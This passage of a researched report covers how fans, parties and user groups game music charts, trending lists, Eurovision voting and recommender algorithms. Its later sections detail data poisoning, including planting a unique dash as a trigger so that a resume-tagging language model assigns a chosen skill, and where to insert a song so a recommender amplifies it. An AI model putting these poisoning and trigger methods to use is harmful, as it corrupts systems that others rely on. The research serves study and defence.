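Fan clubs' instructions for YouTube vary in a similar way. One organiser believed that YouTube counts at most three to five plays of a video per day from a logged-in user. Chinese fans often play a video more than that, so their clubs don't advise logging in. International clubs, whose members play each video less, advise them to log in.

The organisers' hardest task is persuading fans to take part. One fan asked, "Does my small effort as a single user really make a difference?" A single user's effort makes almost no difference, just like one rating among 10,000. Organisers use guilt, telling fans that their idol has nobody else and will suffer if they do nothing. Fan clubs also reward participation by considering it when they give out priority access to concert tickets.

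The organisers estimated that about 10% of a club's followers join in simple daily tasks, 3–5% in complicated ones, and up to 20% around a major event such as an album release. For a club with 500,000 followers, that would mean about 50,000 people doing simple daily tasks and up to 100,000 taking part around a new album. These are guesses by people who may want to look influential, and the study mainly followed successful clubs.

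### Devoted fans, bots and paid manipulation

A song can also get extra plays from automated accounts or from a company paid to push it up the chart. South Koreans call the paid version *sajaegi*, a word for illegal bulk buying. In NPR's *Inside Sajaegi, K-Pop's Open Secret* (2020), the musician Malvo described meeting two men who offered to get him to the top of the charts for more than 300 million won (over $250,000). Korean law punishes chart manipulation with fines of up to 20 million won or up to two years in prison.

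Many people in the industry were sure that sajaegi was common, but NPR found no substantial proof. Prosecutors had dropped a request from four major labels to investigate in 2013, citing a lack of evidence, and a culture ministry inquiry into a suspicious hit from 2018 was inconclusive. A ministry official said irregular streaming could come from fan or sajaegi accounts, and the ministry could not tell them apart. Staff at Stealien, a security firm that had advised Korea's largest streaming service, Melon, doubted that the scheme was easy. They said even tens of thousands of accounts would not be nearly enough to reach number one when a major star was releasing an album.

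Real fans also use methods that resemble fraud. When the K-pop group BTS released *Love Yourself: Tear* in 2018, American fans opened streaming accounts and passed the logins to fans abroad, some of whom used software to disguise their locations. One group said it had distributed more than 1,000 Spotify logins, according to BuzzFeed News' *Fans Are Spoofing Spotify With "Fake Plays"*.

The effect on the chart was probably small. An account streaming three-and-a-half-minute songs around the clock can play about 2,880 a week, so 1,000 accounts could play about 2.9 million. The American chart company Billboard then counted 1,500 streams as one album sale, so those plays would equal about 1,900 sales at most, a modest number for a chart-topping album. Andrea Acosta, a scholar and longtime K-pop fan writing in the online journal Post45, attributes the group's chart success that year largely to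 sales of physical albums.

Acosta argues that fans often act like bots, but that their repetition expresses devotion and they mostly work within rules that the industry wrote and record labels exploited first. A BTS fan in Indonesia told NPR that playing a song all day on one device was not manipulation, but that sajaegi was unfair because powerful people controlled it. The industry analyst Mark Mulligan agreed that streaming services have no rule about how often a person may play a song, and thought they should not have one.

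Critics say these campaigns make a song seem more widely liked than it is. Ten fans who play it 100 times each add as many plays as 1,000 people who play it once. In The Ringer, a culture site owned by Spotify, the music reviewer Todd in the Shadows said most Americans could not name a single BTS song, although he considered the group one of the biggest acts in the country. The critic Steven Hyden added that a small number of people can create "the illusion of a lot of noise".

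The fans' defence seems strong for repeated listening, because a chart of plays isn't meant to count listeners. It is much weaker for muted plays and disguised locations, which put false information into the count. Melon stopped counting muted plays in 2023, but fans can easily get around such a rule. In 2020 Justin Bieber reposted a fan's instructions to play his single "Yummy" quietly while sleeping instead of muting it.

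YouTube's efforts to remove false plays have angered fans who believe theirs were genuine. In February 2020, one fan's count showed views of BTS's new video "ON" falling from about 83 million to 48 million. Paper's *YouTube Responds to BTS Video Views Concerns* described this as a standard precaution against bots. YouTube said only that views may "slow down, freeze, or adjust" while it verifies them, a reply also quoted in Soompi's *YouTube Announces Official View Count For BTS's "ON" MV 24-Hour Debut* (2020). Fans asked how YouTube decided which views were real.

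YouTube routinely makes such corrections. Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues (2024), in *Fake views removal and popularity on YouTube*, followed a thousand French channels for a year and a half and found that YouTube had corrected the view counts of more than 78% of their videos. This makes it less likely that YouTube had singled out BTS, but it doesn't show how many of the deleted views came from people.

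### What Billboard counts as an album sale

Billboard ranks albums in the United States by "units". One album sale counts as one unit, and in 2026 so do 1,000 streams of the album's songs by paying subscribers. At three and a half minutes a song, a subscriber would need to listen for about 58 hours to match one purchase, so a fan with money to spend can do more by buying.

The instructions that Bieber reposted also told fans to buy "Yummy" several times from his website. His manager warned them that copies beyond the fourth or fifth would not count. The song peaked at number two. Record companies had long used similar methods. For example, they included albums with concert tickets and counted them as sales until Billboard banned the practice in 2020.

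Billboard's rules explicitly allowed repeat purchases of downloads. According to Post45, until the rules changed in 2022, a fan could buy up to four digital copies in one transaction and have them all count, then do the same at another approved shop that week. One person using three shops could add 12 sales. Apple's iTunes store allowed only one copy per account, so some fans opened more accounts with temporary email addresses. They still had to pay for the song on each of these Sybil accounts.

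Billboard has changed the value of a stream more often. It began counting streams in its album charts in November 2014, Stereogum reports. At first it gave all streams equal weight, according to its announcement of separate weights for paid and free streams in 2018. The table applies each set of weights to 1.5 million streams.

| Period | Free, ad-supported streams per unit | Paid streams per unit | Units from 1.5 million free streams | Units from 1.5 million paid streams |
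|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2018 change | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2018 to 2025 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 2026 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,500 |
| From January 2027 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

A free stream will count two and a half times as much in January 2027 as it did in 2025, returning to its weight before 2018. Billboard said the 2026 weights reflected growing streaming revenue and changes in consumer behaviour, according to MusicRadar. Houghton (2026) reports in *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts, YouTube Returns* that the 2027 weights followed an annual review of digital revenue.

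Paid streaming brings in more revenue than free streaming, which gives Billboard a reason to favour paid streams. In 2024, subscription services earned the US recorded music industry $11.7 billion and free on-demand services earned it $1.8 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Billboard just made 'free' streams worth more on its US charts* (2025). YouTube, where many people listen without paying, argued that every play should count equally. It stopped supplying data to Billboard in January 2026 and will return in 2027, although paid streams will still count for more.

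Billboard's weights also affect fan campaigns. A free account that plays songs around the clock could add at most 0.8 units a week under the 2018 weights, and 1.9 under those for 2027. Free accounts are the easiest to multiply because they have no subscription fee. By counting free plays for more, the new weights make the chart more dependent on streaming services to detect false plays.

### Manufactured trends in Turkey and India

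Fan campaigns also target lists of trending topics. In December 2020 Weibo moved entertainment topics to a separate list after fan clubs had repeatedly pushed their idols up the main one. Political groups and advertisers have used similar methods on Twitter (now X).

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how companies manufactured Twitter trends in Turkey by astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. The attackers controlled bots and ordinary people's hijacked accounts. At a chosen moment, hundreds of these accounts each posted the client's slogan beside a string of random Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The attackers usually deleted the posts within minutes, often before the slogan had reached the trending list. Twitter's formula still counted the deleted posts, so the slogan trended with no visible trace of how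 it had got there.

Elmas and colleagues confirmed this by signing up a decoy account for a free-followers scheme that collected passwords. Over six months, the attackers used the account to post and delete 563 tweets. The researchers then searched a 1% sample of all tweets for bursts of deleted nonsense tweets. They found 32,895 attacked trends between June 2015 and September 2019, involving 108,682 accounts. In the summer of 2019, attacked topics made up an average of 47.5% of those that reached Turkey's daily top five.

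Some of these slogans later attracted real interest. "Syrians Get Out!", for example, started with an attack and then set off a public controversy. Another slogan, which advertised a café, got attention only from the attackers' accounts. Twitter acknowledged the attacks in July 2019, but an updated version of the paper reports that they were still going on in February 2021.

The Indian campaigns relied on willing supporters. Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (*Trend Alert*, 2021) joined more than 600 public WhatsApp groups that supported the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) before the 2019 general election. They found messages announcing 75 campaigns, each with a hashtag, a starting time and a link to a document of ready-made tweets. For 42 of the campaigns, the official app of the party's leader, Narendra Modi, offered the same tweets.

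One campaign to promote a hashtag praising Modi's strength was due to start at 9 a.m. on 19 March. By 9:05, 68 people had posted almost 500 of the ready-made tweets. By 9:30, there were 4,800 tweets and the hashtag was trending across India, where it remained on the list until 5 p.m.

An average of 141 people copied tweets from the document in each of the 75 campaigns. The country had 34 million Twitter users, yet 69 of the hashtags trended nationwide. A later paper using the same data reports 62, but either figure is a high success rate for so few organised participants. Others helped by retweeting or joining in, and most successful hashtags had about 5,000 tweets within half an hour.

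Jakesch and colleagues also looked for campaigns whose announcements they had not seen. Repeated text made up more than 20% of tweets in all 75 known campaigns, but almost never in ordinary hashtags about Indian cities. They applied that threshold to other hashtags used by the same participants and found 1,131 that were probably manipulated. A stricter threshold of 35% reduced the count to 624.

Most participants joined only one or two campaigns, and Jakesch and colleagues found no sign of payment. They conclude that the participants' support was genuine, which distinguishes the campaigns from those that use paid posters or bots. It is hard to call a tweet a misreport if the person posting it agrees with it. But the timing misleads other users, because a trending list is meant to pick up a sudden rise in interest, and here a party had scheduled the rise. Twitter's rules were little help,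 because they banned coordinating "artificial engagement" but allowed people to coordinate to express their views.

### How much attention a trending place adds

The effect of being on the trending list is hard to measure because topics usually trend when something has happened that people would discuss anyway. The manufactured trends avoided this problem because no outside event had caused them. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) studied 418 hashtags from Turkey and the 75 from India. They removed the tweets that the organisers had planted and looked at people who used a hashtag that nobody they followed had used. These people had most likely found it on the trending list.

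The model compares the number of tweets using each hashtag before and after it reached the trending list, allowing for any rise already under way. In the model, trending multiplies the expected number of tweets by e<sup>λ</sup>. The estimates of λ were between 0.47 and 0.83, which means 60% to 130% more tweets. But the starting numbers were so low that the increase was only about one extra tweet a minute, and it faded quickly.

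In India, successful hashtags stayed on the trending list for about ten hours and gathered 42,400 tweets on average. Even at one extra tweet a minute, the list would have added only 600 tweets, or 1.4% of the total. The true effect may be larger, because the method excludes everyone who followed an account that had already used the hashtag, including millions of followers of BJP accounts. It also misses people who read about a topic without tweeting.

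People who found a hashtag through the trending list were less active and had fewer connections than other participants. Their followers were also less likely to have seen the hashtag already. A place on the list may therefore help a campaign more by reaching new people than by adding tweets. It may also help to attract journalists, since news outlets covered 32 of the 75 Indian campaigns, though some might have done so anyway.

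### Eurovision's public vote

Viewers of the Eurovision Song Contest can vote several times for the same song. Since 2016, each country's viewers and its professional jury have awarded separate sets of points, with 12 for their favourite, 10 for the next, and 8 down to 1 for the rest of their top ten. The organiser, an association of public broadcasters called the European Broadcasting Union, explained this system in *Eurovision Song Contest voting set for massive change* (2016).

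Until 2025 a Eurovision viewer could cast 20 votes with each payment method. If the leading song in a small country got one vote each from 3,000 casual viewers, 151 determined people could win the country's 12 points for another song by casting 20 votes each. Viewers can't vote against a song, so those who dislike the group's choice can only divide their votes among its rivals.

Israel's entry won the 2025 Eurovision public vote after government-sponsored promotion, according to the news site ESCXTRA (2025). An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2026) accuses Israel's foreign ministry of using campaigns over several years to manipulate the public vote. The contest's director, Martin Green, called the 2025 outcome a "valid and robust result". Slovenia's broadcaster led calls for a detailed report on the 2024 and 2025 votes, but member broadcasters received only a summary, according to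 *Eurovision 2026* (Carniel, 2026).

Without those details, outsiders can't tell how many votes the promotion produced. Advertising doesn't create false votes, and many viewers may have liked the song. Others may have voted to support Israel rather than judge the music, like the players who gave *The Last of Us Part II* a zero on moral grounds.

For 2026 the EBU cut the limit from 20 votes per payment method to 10, according to Eurovisionworld's *Eurovision rule changes for 2026*. The determined group in the example would now need 301 people instead of 151. But the lower limit doesn't change which of two equally committed groups of fans wins, because it halves the votes of both.

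The EBU also expanded its systems for detecting coordinated voting and brought juries back to the semi-finals, each with seven members instead of five, according to Daily Sabah's *EBU reshapes Eurovision voting to restore audience trust*. Juries had lost their semi-final vote after 2022, when six of them ranked one another's countries suspiciously high.

Bulgaria won both the jury and the public vote in 2026. Israel again finished second overall, but came no higher than third with the public. This result doesn't show that the lower limit worked, because the songs were different and the EBU had changed several rules at once. Five countries also boycotted the contest over the war in Gaza, according to DW.

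The Eurovision rules for 2027 still let artists and broadcasters ask for votes but ban disproportionate promotion, including large-scale or state-backed campaigns, according to Eurovisionworld's *EBU updates rules for Eurovision 2027* (2026). This ban addresses the complaint about 2025 more directly than a limit on votes does. It will be harder to apply to supporters, such as fan clubs, who organise themselves without instructions from a broadcaster or a government.

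## Users who train their own recommendations, 2016–2026

Services such as Spotify, TikTok and Instagram choose what to show each person largely from that person's own likes, skips and viewing time, so a user's influence over their own feed doesn't shrink as the service gains users. A fan who plays one song all night hardly affects a national chart, but she can easily fill her own recommendations with similar songs. Researchers call it "strategization" when people adapt what they like, skip or watch to change what an algorithm will recommend later.

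To train their recommendations, people need some idea of how the algorithm works. For *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and identified ten "folk theories", or informal explanations of why some posts appear and others don't, which participants used to make plans. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) suggests that users often hold several competing theories because no single one explains everything they see. Some participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) thought of their feeds as mirrors of their identity and worried that the feeds revealed more about them than they intended.

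Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they took steps to shape their feeds. One pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't enjoy whenever their feed became too dark. When asked what they would watch to see less make-up content, most respondents chose American football or weightlifting. The respondents were paid online workers and were older than TikTok's typical users. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 said they had interacted with content or avoided it to influence other users' feeds.

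### Skipping a video she likes

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each recommendation in the way that is best for her at that moment, while a strategic user chooses the responses she expects to benefit her most over all future recommendations, given her beliefs about the algorithm.

Their example is a user who would enjoy a cat video but fears that if she watches it, she will be shown only cat videos from then on. Suppose a cat video is worth 2 to her, other videos are worth 3 on average, and skipping is worth nothing. Ten more videos will follow. If she watches the cat video, she gets 2 now and 20 from ten more cat videos, or 22 in all. If she skips it, she gets nothing now and 30 later. A naive user watches, because 2 is more than 0, while a strategic user skips. With these numbers, skipping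 is better whenever more than two videos are still to come.

Her best response also depends on how she thinks the algorithm works. If she believes that only likes count, she can watch the video without liking it and expect a total of 32. But if the platform measures viewing time, she will get 22.

A user who skips a video she would enjoy is misreporting if the platform treats a skip as a dislike. Like a seller's cousin who leaves a false five-star rating, she is trying to get the result she wants. Unlike his rating, which misleads shoppers, her skip mainly affects her own feed.

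### The music-player experiment

A platform can't easily tell whether users reason this way, because a click may reflect both a user's taste and her beliefs about the algorithm. To separate the two, Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

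The player chose songs at random for everyone, so only the instructions differed. Half of the participants read at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. The other half read that the study aimed to learn what music the general population liked. Everyone then had a five-minute warm-up session and a second session, for which Cen and colleagues randomly split them into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They told the third group neither.

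The group that heard about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 in the group that heard about listening time. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, although these averages work out at 1.8. The first group gave about three more likes and dislikes than people who had no information, and the second gave about three fewer.

Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants gave up some enjoyment of the music to provide the algorithm with more information.

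Participants might instead have been trying to please the experimenters. Cen and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, partly because the listening-time group rated fewer songs even though its instructions did not mention ratings. Each participant also saw only one description of the study's purpose, which made it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. A shared wish to please would also not obviously explain why people under 35 responded to the promise of recommendations mainly by skipping songs, while older people mainly used likes and the other controls.

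These arguments are more convincing against simple obedience than against helpfulness. The people who expected recommendations had also read that they were testing an algorithm for discovering music, so some may have pressed more buttons to give it a fair test. If participants were acting for their own benefit, the information about likes should also have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but the study found no clear sign that it did. Cen and colleagues suggest that people already believed likes were the best way to influence an algorithm, whatever the instructions said.

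The number of likes also doesn't show whether anyone lied, because somebody who learns that likes count may start honestly liking every song she enjoys, when previously she didn't bother. Pressing a button also takes far less time and effort than sitting through a bad song. The group told about listening time seemed to vary its listening more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant.

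In a survey after the experiment, some participants did describe giving false feedback. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like to get more punk music, explaining that "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another gave likes to YouTube videos they didn't enjoy and dislikes to ones they did, to be "purposefully unpredictable". Others kept separate accounts or used private browsing.

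About 47% of participants reported strategizing on the platforms they normally used, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question may also have encouraged people to say yes, because it offered examples such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to hear similar ones.

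### Why unusual tastes reward exaggeration

Haupt and colleagues found that some users have reason to exaggerate even when the platform's goals exactly match their own. In their model, a service first shows a new user a mixture of content to learn her tastes.

In a simplified version, 90 of every 100 new listeners on a music service are pop fans and 10 are jazz fans. Each group likes 80% of the songs in its own genre and none in the other's, and both like 90% of big hits. The service offers each newcomer a pop song, a hit and a jazz song. From then on, it recommends either pop or jazz.

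Suppose a music service offers a jazz fan a pop song, a hit and a jazz song. She skips the pop song, plays the hit and dislikes the jazz song. If she honestly skips the jazz song, her history matches that of a pop fan who disliked the pop song. Nine in ten listeners with that history are pop fans, so the service gives her pop. If she plays the jazz song despite disliking it, the service can identify her as a jazz fan and give her a feed she likes. A pop fan who dislikes the pop song has no need to exaggerate his taste, because the service's best guess is already that he likes pop.

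Jazz fans may also avoid songs that everyone likes. Suppose the service offers only the pop song and the hit at first. If other jazz fans always skip the hit, anyone who plays it looks like a pop fan. Of every 100 newcomers, about 12 would skip both songs, and 10 of those would be jazz fans, so a jazz fan benefits from skipping the hit too. If the other jazz fans were honest, only about three newcomers would skip both, and most of them would be pop fans, so a jazz fan would gain nothing by skipping the hit. When some jazz fans exaggerate, the rest therefore lose more by being honest. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, members of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the others in their group were honest.

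A service could reduce the pressure to exaggerate by assuming that minorities are somewhat larger than its data suggest, though it would then misjudge more of the majority. It could also promise to ignore plays of universally popular songs, or start with songs that distinguish tastes more clearly. In the TikTok survey, around 30% of respondents said they would watch different things if the app had a private mode that did not record their viewing. Some wanted to hide embarrassing viewing, and others wanted to watch videos they feared would "clog" their feed.

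The minority-taste result is still mainly theoretical. The model assumes that users know exactly how the service makes its recommendations, and the survey covered whether people shaped their feeds, but not whether those with unusual tastes did so more.

### When the platform gains and when it is misled

Users who act strategically can correct a platform's mistakes. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe a film service that gains from every click and sorts users into only three types: horror fans, comedy fans and people who click on anything. The service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and one user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classes her as someone who clicks on anything and recommends all the films equally often, so she clicks on half of its recommendations.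 If she ignores the two comedies she likes, it recommends almost nothing but horror and she clicks on about 80%, which leaves both her and the service better off.

Her false reports become a problem when the service considers a new algorithm. Suppose it plans to stop recommending violent or crude films, which would leave only the two comedies she likes. In its data she never clicks on comedies, so it expects to lose her clicks, but she would actually click on every recommendation. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such predictions can be badly wrong even when the new algorithm differs only slightly from the old one and the service can model each user in fine detail. They also show that a user's strategic behavior never leaves the service worse off when the algorithm stays the same and the service's interests match the user's.

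A platform can also misread users' behaviour when it tests a new algorithm. If users press "like" more often after a change, they may prefer the new recommendations, or they may be trying harder to correct them. The platform could instead rely on behaviour that users are less likely to control deliberately, such as how fast they scroll, but users who find out may start controlling that too.

Changes in user behaviour can also have lasting effects on recommendations when nobody is being strategic. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, and the recommender learned from their new behaviour. This made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended, although the campaign was not meant to do that.

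### How well the signals work on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok's app responds when a user loses interest in a topic. They ran automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting and skipped everything else. They then copied these accounts, keeping the same viewing history. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested".

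Marking videos and skipping them both reduced the amount of content on the topic. Marking usually worked better, even though the accounts that marked videos had watched them first. But the marking option is hard to find, because users must open the "Share" menu or press and hold on a video.

The effect often did not last. When some of the copies went back to watching videos on the topic, many of their feeds filled up with it again, though this happened less often with sports betting. On TikTok, the cat-video user might therefore have to keep skipping cat videos, losing 2 each time. If she watched a few, her feed could fill up with them again.

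### Feeds that take written instructions

According to *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), most users can be expected to choose whatever they like best without strategizing, and letting them state their preferences directly would further reduce the incentive to manipulate recommendations. For example, a user who skips cat videos to avoid being shown more of them would have less reason to do so if she could ask for fewer.

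Large platforms added more direct controls in 2026. In June, Instagram extended its personalization controls to its main feed, although users could not ask for more posts from accounts they followed (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). In August, YouTube began letting users create several custom feeds (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube enables users to create multiple custom feeds*). In October, Facebook began letting people steer their Feed and Reels with written prompts (MediaPost, 2026, *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization*).

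Separate feeds would help the horror fan, who could keep one for horror and another for comedy. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry had recommended offering users a choice of algorithms for a similar reason. Written requests would help the jazz fan, who could name her favourite genre without playing songs she dislikes. They would also let the cat-video user enjoy one video without being recommended ten more. But unless the platform gives more weight to what she writes than to what she watches, she still has a reason to skip the video.

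People also find it hard to describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, built custom feeds for users of the social network Bluesky. Participants significantly preferred feeds based on a guided interview to feeds based on their own written descriptions, because people often fail to foresee gaps and unusual cases. *PILOT* (2025) describes a feed with a record of each user's preferences, which the user can inspect, edit, pause or restore to an earlier version. Users would then have to guess less about what the system has learned from them.

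Written requests can be strategic too. Someone who expects a feed to underreact might ask for no politics at all when she would like a little. A preference for one feed over another also doesn't show whether people who can write instructions will click more honestly.

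## Groups that coordinate their data against a platform's algorithm, 2019–2026

A user who skips cat videos mainly changes her own feed. To change what a platform recommends or pays to everybody, she needs other people to change their data too. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action when a group agrees to do it to steer a platform's algorithm. A music chart adds up plays, so fans who stream a song together have to compete with everyone else's plays. Many platforms instead use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. A group too small to affect any total can sometimes plant a pattern that the software will pick up.

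### Withholding data, falsifying it or giving it to a rival

The simplest thing a group can do is stop supplying data. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated what would happen to a film recommender if some users did this. Unlike boycotters, who leave the service, data strikers delete their ratings but keep using it, and get the same generic list as a new visitor.

The simulations used a smaller and a larger set of ratings from the film site MovieLens. When 30% of users in the smaller set went on strike, the recommender lost about half of the benefit of personalisation. In the larger set it lost 37%, and nearly all of that loss fell on the strikers. Users who had not joined lost about 25% of the benefit in the smaller set but only 4% in the larger one, where many people with similar tastes remained.

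Boycotts did far more damage than strikes. In the smaller dataset, a 30% strike lowered the main measure of successful recommendations from 77.4% to 76.7%, while a 30% boycott lowered it to 53.9%. Vincent, Hecht and Sen argue that even small losses could be expensive, since personalisation is very valuable to companies such as Netflix. They also call a 30% strike realistic, because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28–35% of consumers had boycotted or bought a product for political reasons. But those surveys covered all causes and companies, so far fewer people would presumably join any one campaign.

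Strikers have the most effect on people like themselves. When half of the women in the simulation withheld their ratings, recommendations for the remaining women worsened about four times as much as those for men. That could help a competitor attract those women, but it might also discourage women from striking on behalf of other women.

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) use "data leverage" to mean the power people have over technology companies because the companies' products depend on people's data. They write that people can withhold their data (a data strike), falsify it (data poisoning) or give it to a competitor. Only poisoning is misreporting. In one of their examples of poisoning, someone who dislikes pop leaves a pop playlist running in an empty room so that the service will recommend pop to other people who dislike it.

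A strike needs many participants, because a company with billions of ratings loses little if a few are missing. A small group may do better by giving its data to a competitor that has little data of its own. If about 20% of a system's users did this, the competitor could reach around 80% of the best performance possible with everybody's data. Poisoning can also work on a small scale. Vincent, Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which less than 1% of the training data was enough to change a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. But if the company finds and deletes the false data, poisoning has no more effect than a strike.

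### How small a group can be

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group must be to plant a pattern. In their model, α is the share of people who belong to the group. P₀ describes the data that people ordinarily supply, and P* describes the data that members supply after changing it. The platform trains on the mixture:

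P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

Suppose a freelance site trains a classifier to tag resumes with skills. A group wants the classifier to tag every resume containing an unusual mark as "database administrator". Its members add the mark to their own resumes and claim that skill, whether or not they have it. If the group supplies a fraction α of the training resumes, its success, S(α), is the probability that an ordinary resume would get the tag if somebody added the mark to it. The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a chosen level of success.

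Hardt and colleagues proved that success is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of outsiders for each member. The share of ordinary resumes that already contain the mark is ξ, and Δ measures how strongly those resumes point to some other tag. Δ is 0 if "database administrator" is already the most likely tag for a resume with the mark, and it cannot exceed 1. The last term, ε, measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one for its data.

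If 10 in every million ordinary resumes contain the mark, Δ is 1 and the classifier is perfect, a group of 100 members in a million is guaranteed 90% success, because the ten ordinary resumes cancel the effect of at most ten members. A group of 1,000 members would be guaranteed 99%. If the group instead used an ordinary word that appears in 1% of resumes as its mark, it would need about 91,000 members to guarantee 90%.

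An imperfect classifier is harder to control because it may fail to learn the pattern. If ε is 5%, the group needs about 210 members instead of 100. Groups of these sizes are guaranteed to succeed, but smaller ones might too.

Often members can change their text but not the tag that the platform trains on. In that case only members who really are database administrators add the mark, and the group has to overcome whatever else a resume says about its owner. The guarantee then depends on p, the smallest probability that any kind of resume has the target tag:

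S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p)/(pα)] × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

With a perfect classifier and the same rare mark, the group needs up to 900 members in a million if p is 10%, and up to 9,900 if p is 1%.

A group may also want a classifier to ignore a feature, such as the length of a video or a worker's age. Members then report the label that would be most likely if nobody knew that feature. This usually takes more people, because the pattern they want to erase is also in everyone else's data. If the feature shifts the probability of a label by one percentage point on average, the guarantee of 90% success requires about 17% of all users to take part. Members also need to know what the ordinary data look like, which they can estimate by pooling their own.

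### A small dash in every twentieth word

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 resumes from a freelance platform. They used 25,000 to train a language model that tagged resumes with up to ten software and IT skills, and kept the rest for testing. Simulated members of the group inserted a small dash that no other resume contained after every 20 words in their resumes. The experiment took more than 2,000 training runs.

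When members could change both the text and the skill tags, fewer than 100 altered resumes gave the group almost complete control over how the model tagged any resume containing the dash. When they could change only the text, the group needed to include about 10% of the people who already had the target skill. That was about 250 resumes for database administrators, the rarest of the three skills tested, and 1,250 for software developers, the most common. Even then, the model reliably included the target skill among its tags but did not reliably rank it first.

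The other results also fit the theory. The dash worked about equally well whether it appeared every 10 words or every 50, since it was unique either way. Groups had less success with a model trained for less time. They had more success controlling the top-ranked skill when Hardt and colleagues randomly scrambled some of the labels, which weakened the evidence for other skills.

This version of the strategy would fail if a platform stripped unusual symbols, including the dash, from resumes before training, though a group might switch to an odd phrase. The experiment assumed that every member followed the instructions exactly.

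Hardt and colleagues also model whether people will join. They suppose that joining costs each person c and that outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit. A self-interested person then joins only if the group's success, S(α), is greater than c/(1 − γ). If joining costs 0.2 on a scale where complete success is worth 1, and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once S(α) passes 0.4. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the threshold is 2, so nobody joins. A secret mark helps because outsiders can't use it.

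### One new song in the right place

Fans can add a song to a playlist without lying, whereas changing labels may require people to lie about their skills. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studied fans who want a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist's new song. Each simulated fan inserted the song once into a playlist and changed nothing else. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested this on a recommender that suggests songs to continue a playlist, which the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers. They trained it on a million Spotify playlists, of which the groups controlled between 10 and 20,000.

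They measured amplification, the share of other people's playlists for which the system recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the group altered. A value of 1 means that the song is recommended in proportion to the group's size. Groups with about 0.025% of the playlists, or roughly 250, achieved an amplification of up to 25. At that level, the system recommends the song to about 60 of every 10,000 listeners instead of two or three, which is 40 times as often as it recommends an average song that appears in equally many playlists.

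Small groups of fans did best when they placed the song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Groups of the same size that put it in a random or fixed position gained essentially nothing. Almost half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so the system had very few other examples of what might follow them, and a single playlist could determine what it predicted next. A dash in a resume has the same advantage.

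Groups that controlled at least 0.1% of playlists could also place the new song just before songs that were popular among members and compete directly with other fans' choices. At 2% of playlists, this produced an amplification of about 10.

Fans would not normally know which songs are rarest in a company's training data, so Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried using Spotify's public play counts. Even though these counts dated from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017, a group with 1% of playlists achieved more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information. A group with 0.1% achieved about half.

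Other listeners lost little. When a campaign included more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a song the listener would have wanted. The displaced songs came from artists of all levels of popularity, so no particular rival suffered. But the experiment had no real listeners, so it did not test whether people would skip the new song, and a recommendation is worth little to an artist if they do.

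### DoorDash drivers who decline

Workers have often tried to steer the algorithms that assign their jobs. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) collects 30 documented cases of collective action, mostly by workers but also by users. Uber drivers have logged out together so that the app would register a shortage and raise fares. Amazon drivers have hung phones in trees to get an advantage in job offers that depend on location. Facebook users have checked in at places they were not visiting to confuse any police who were monitoring a protest.

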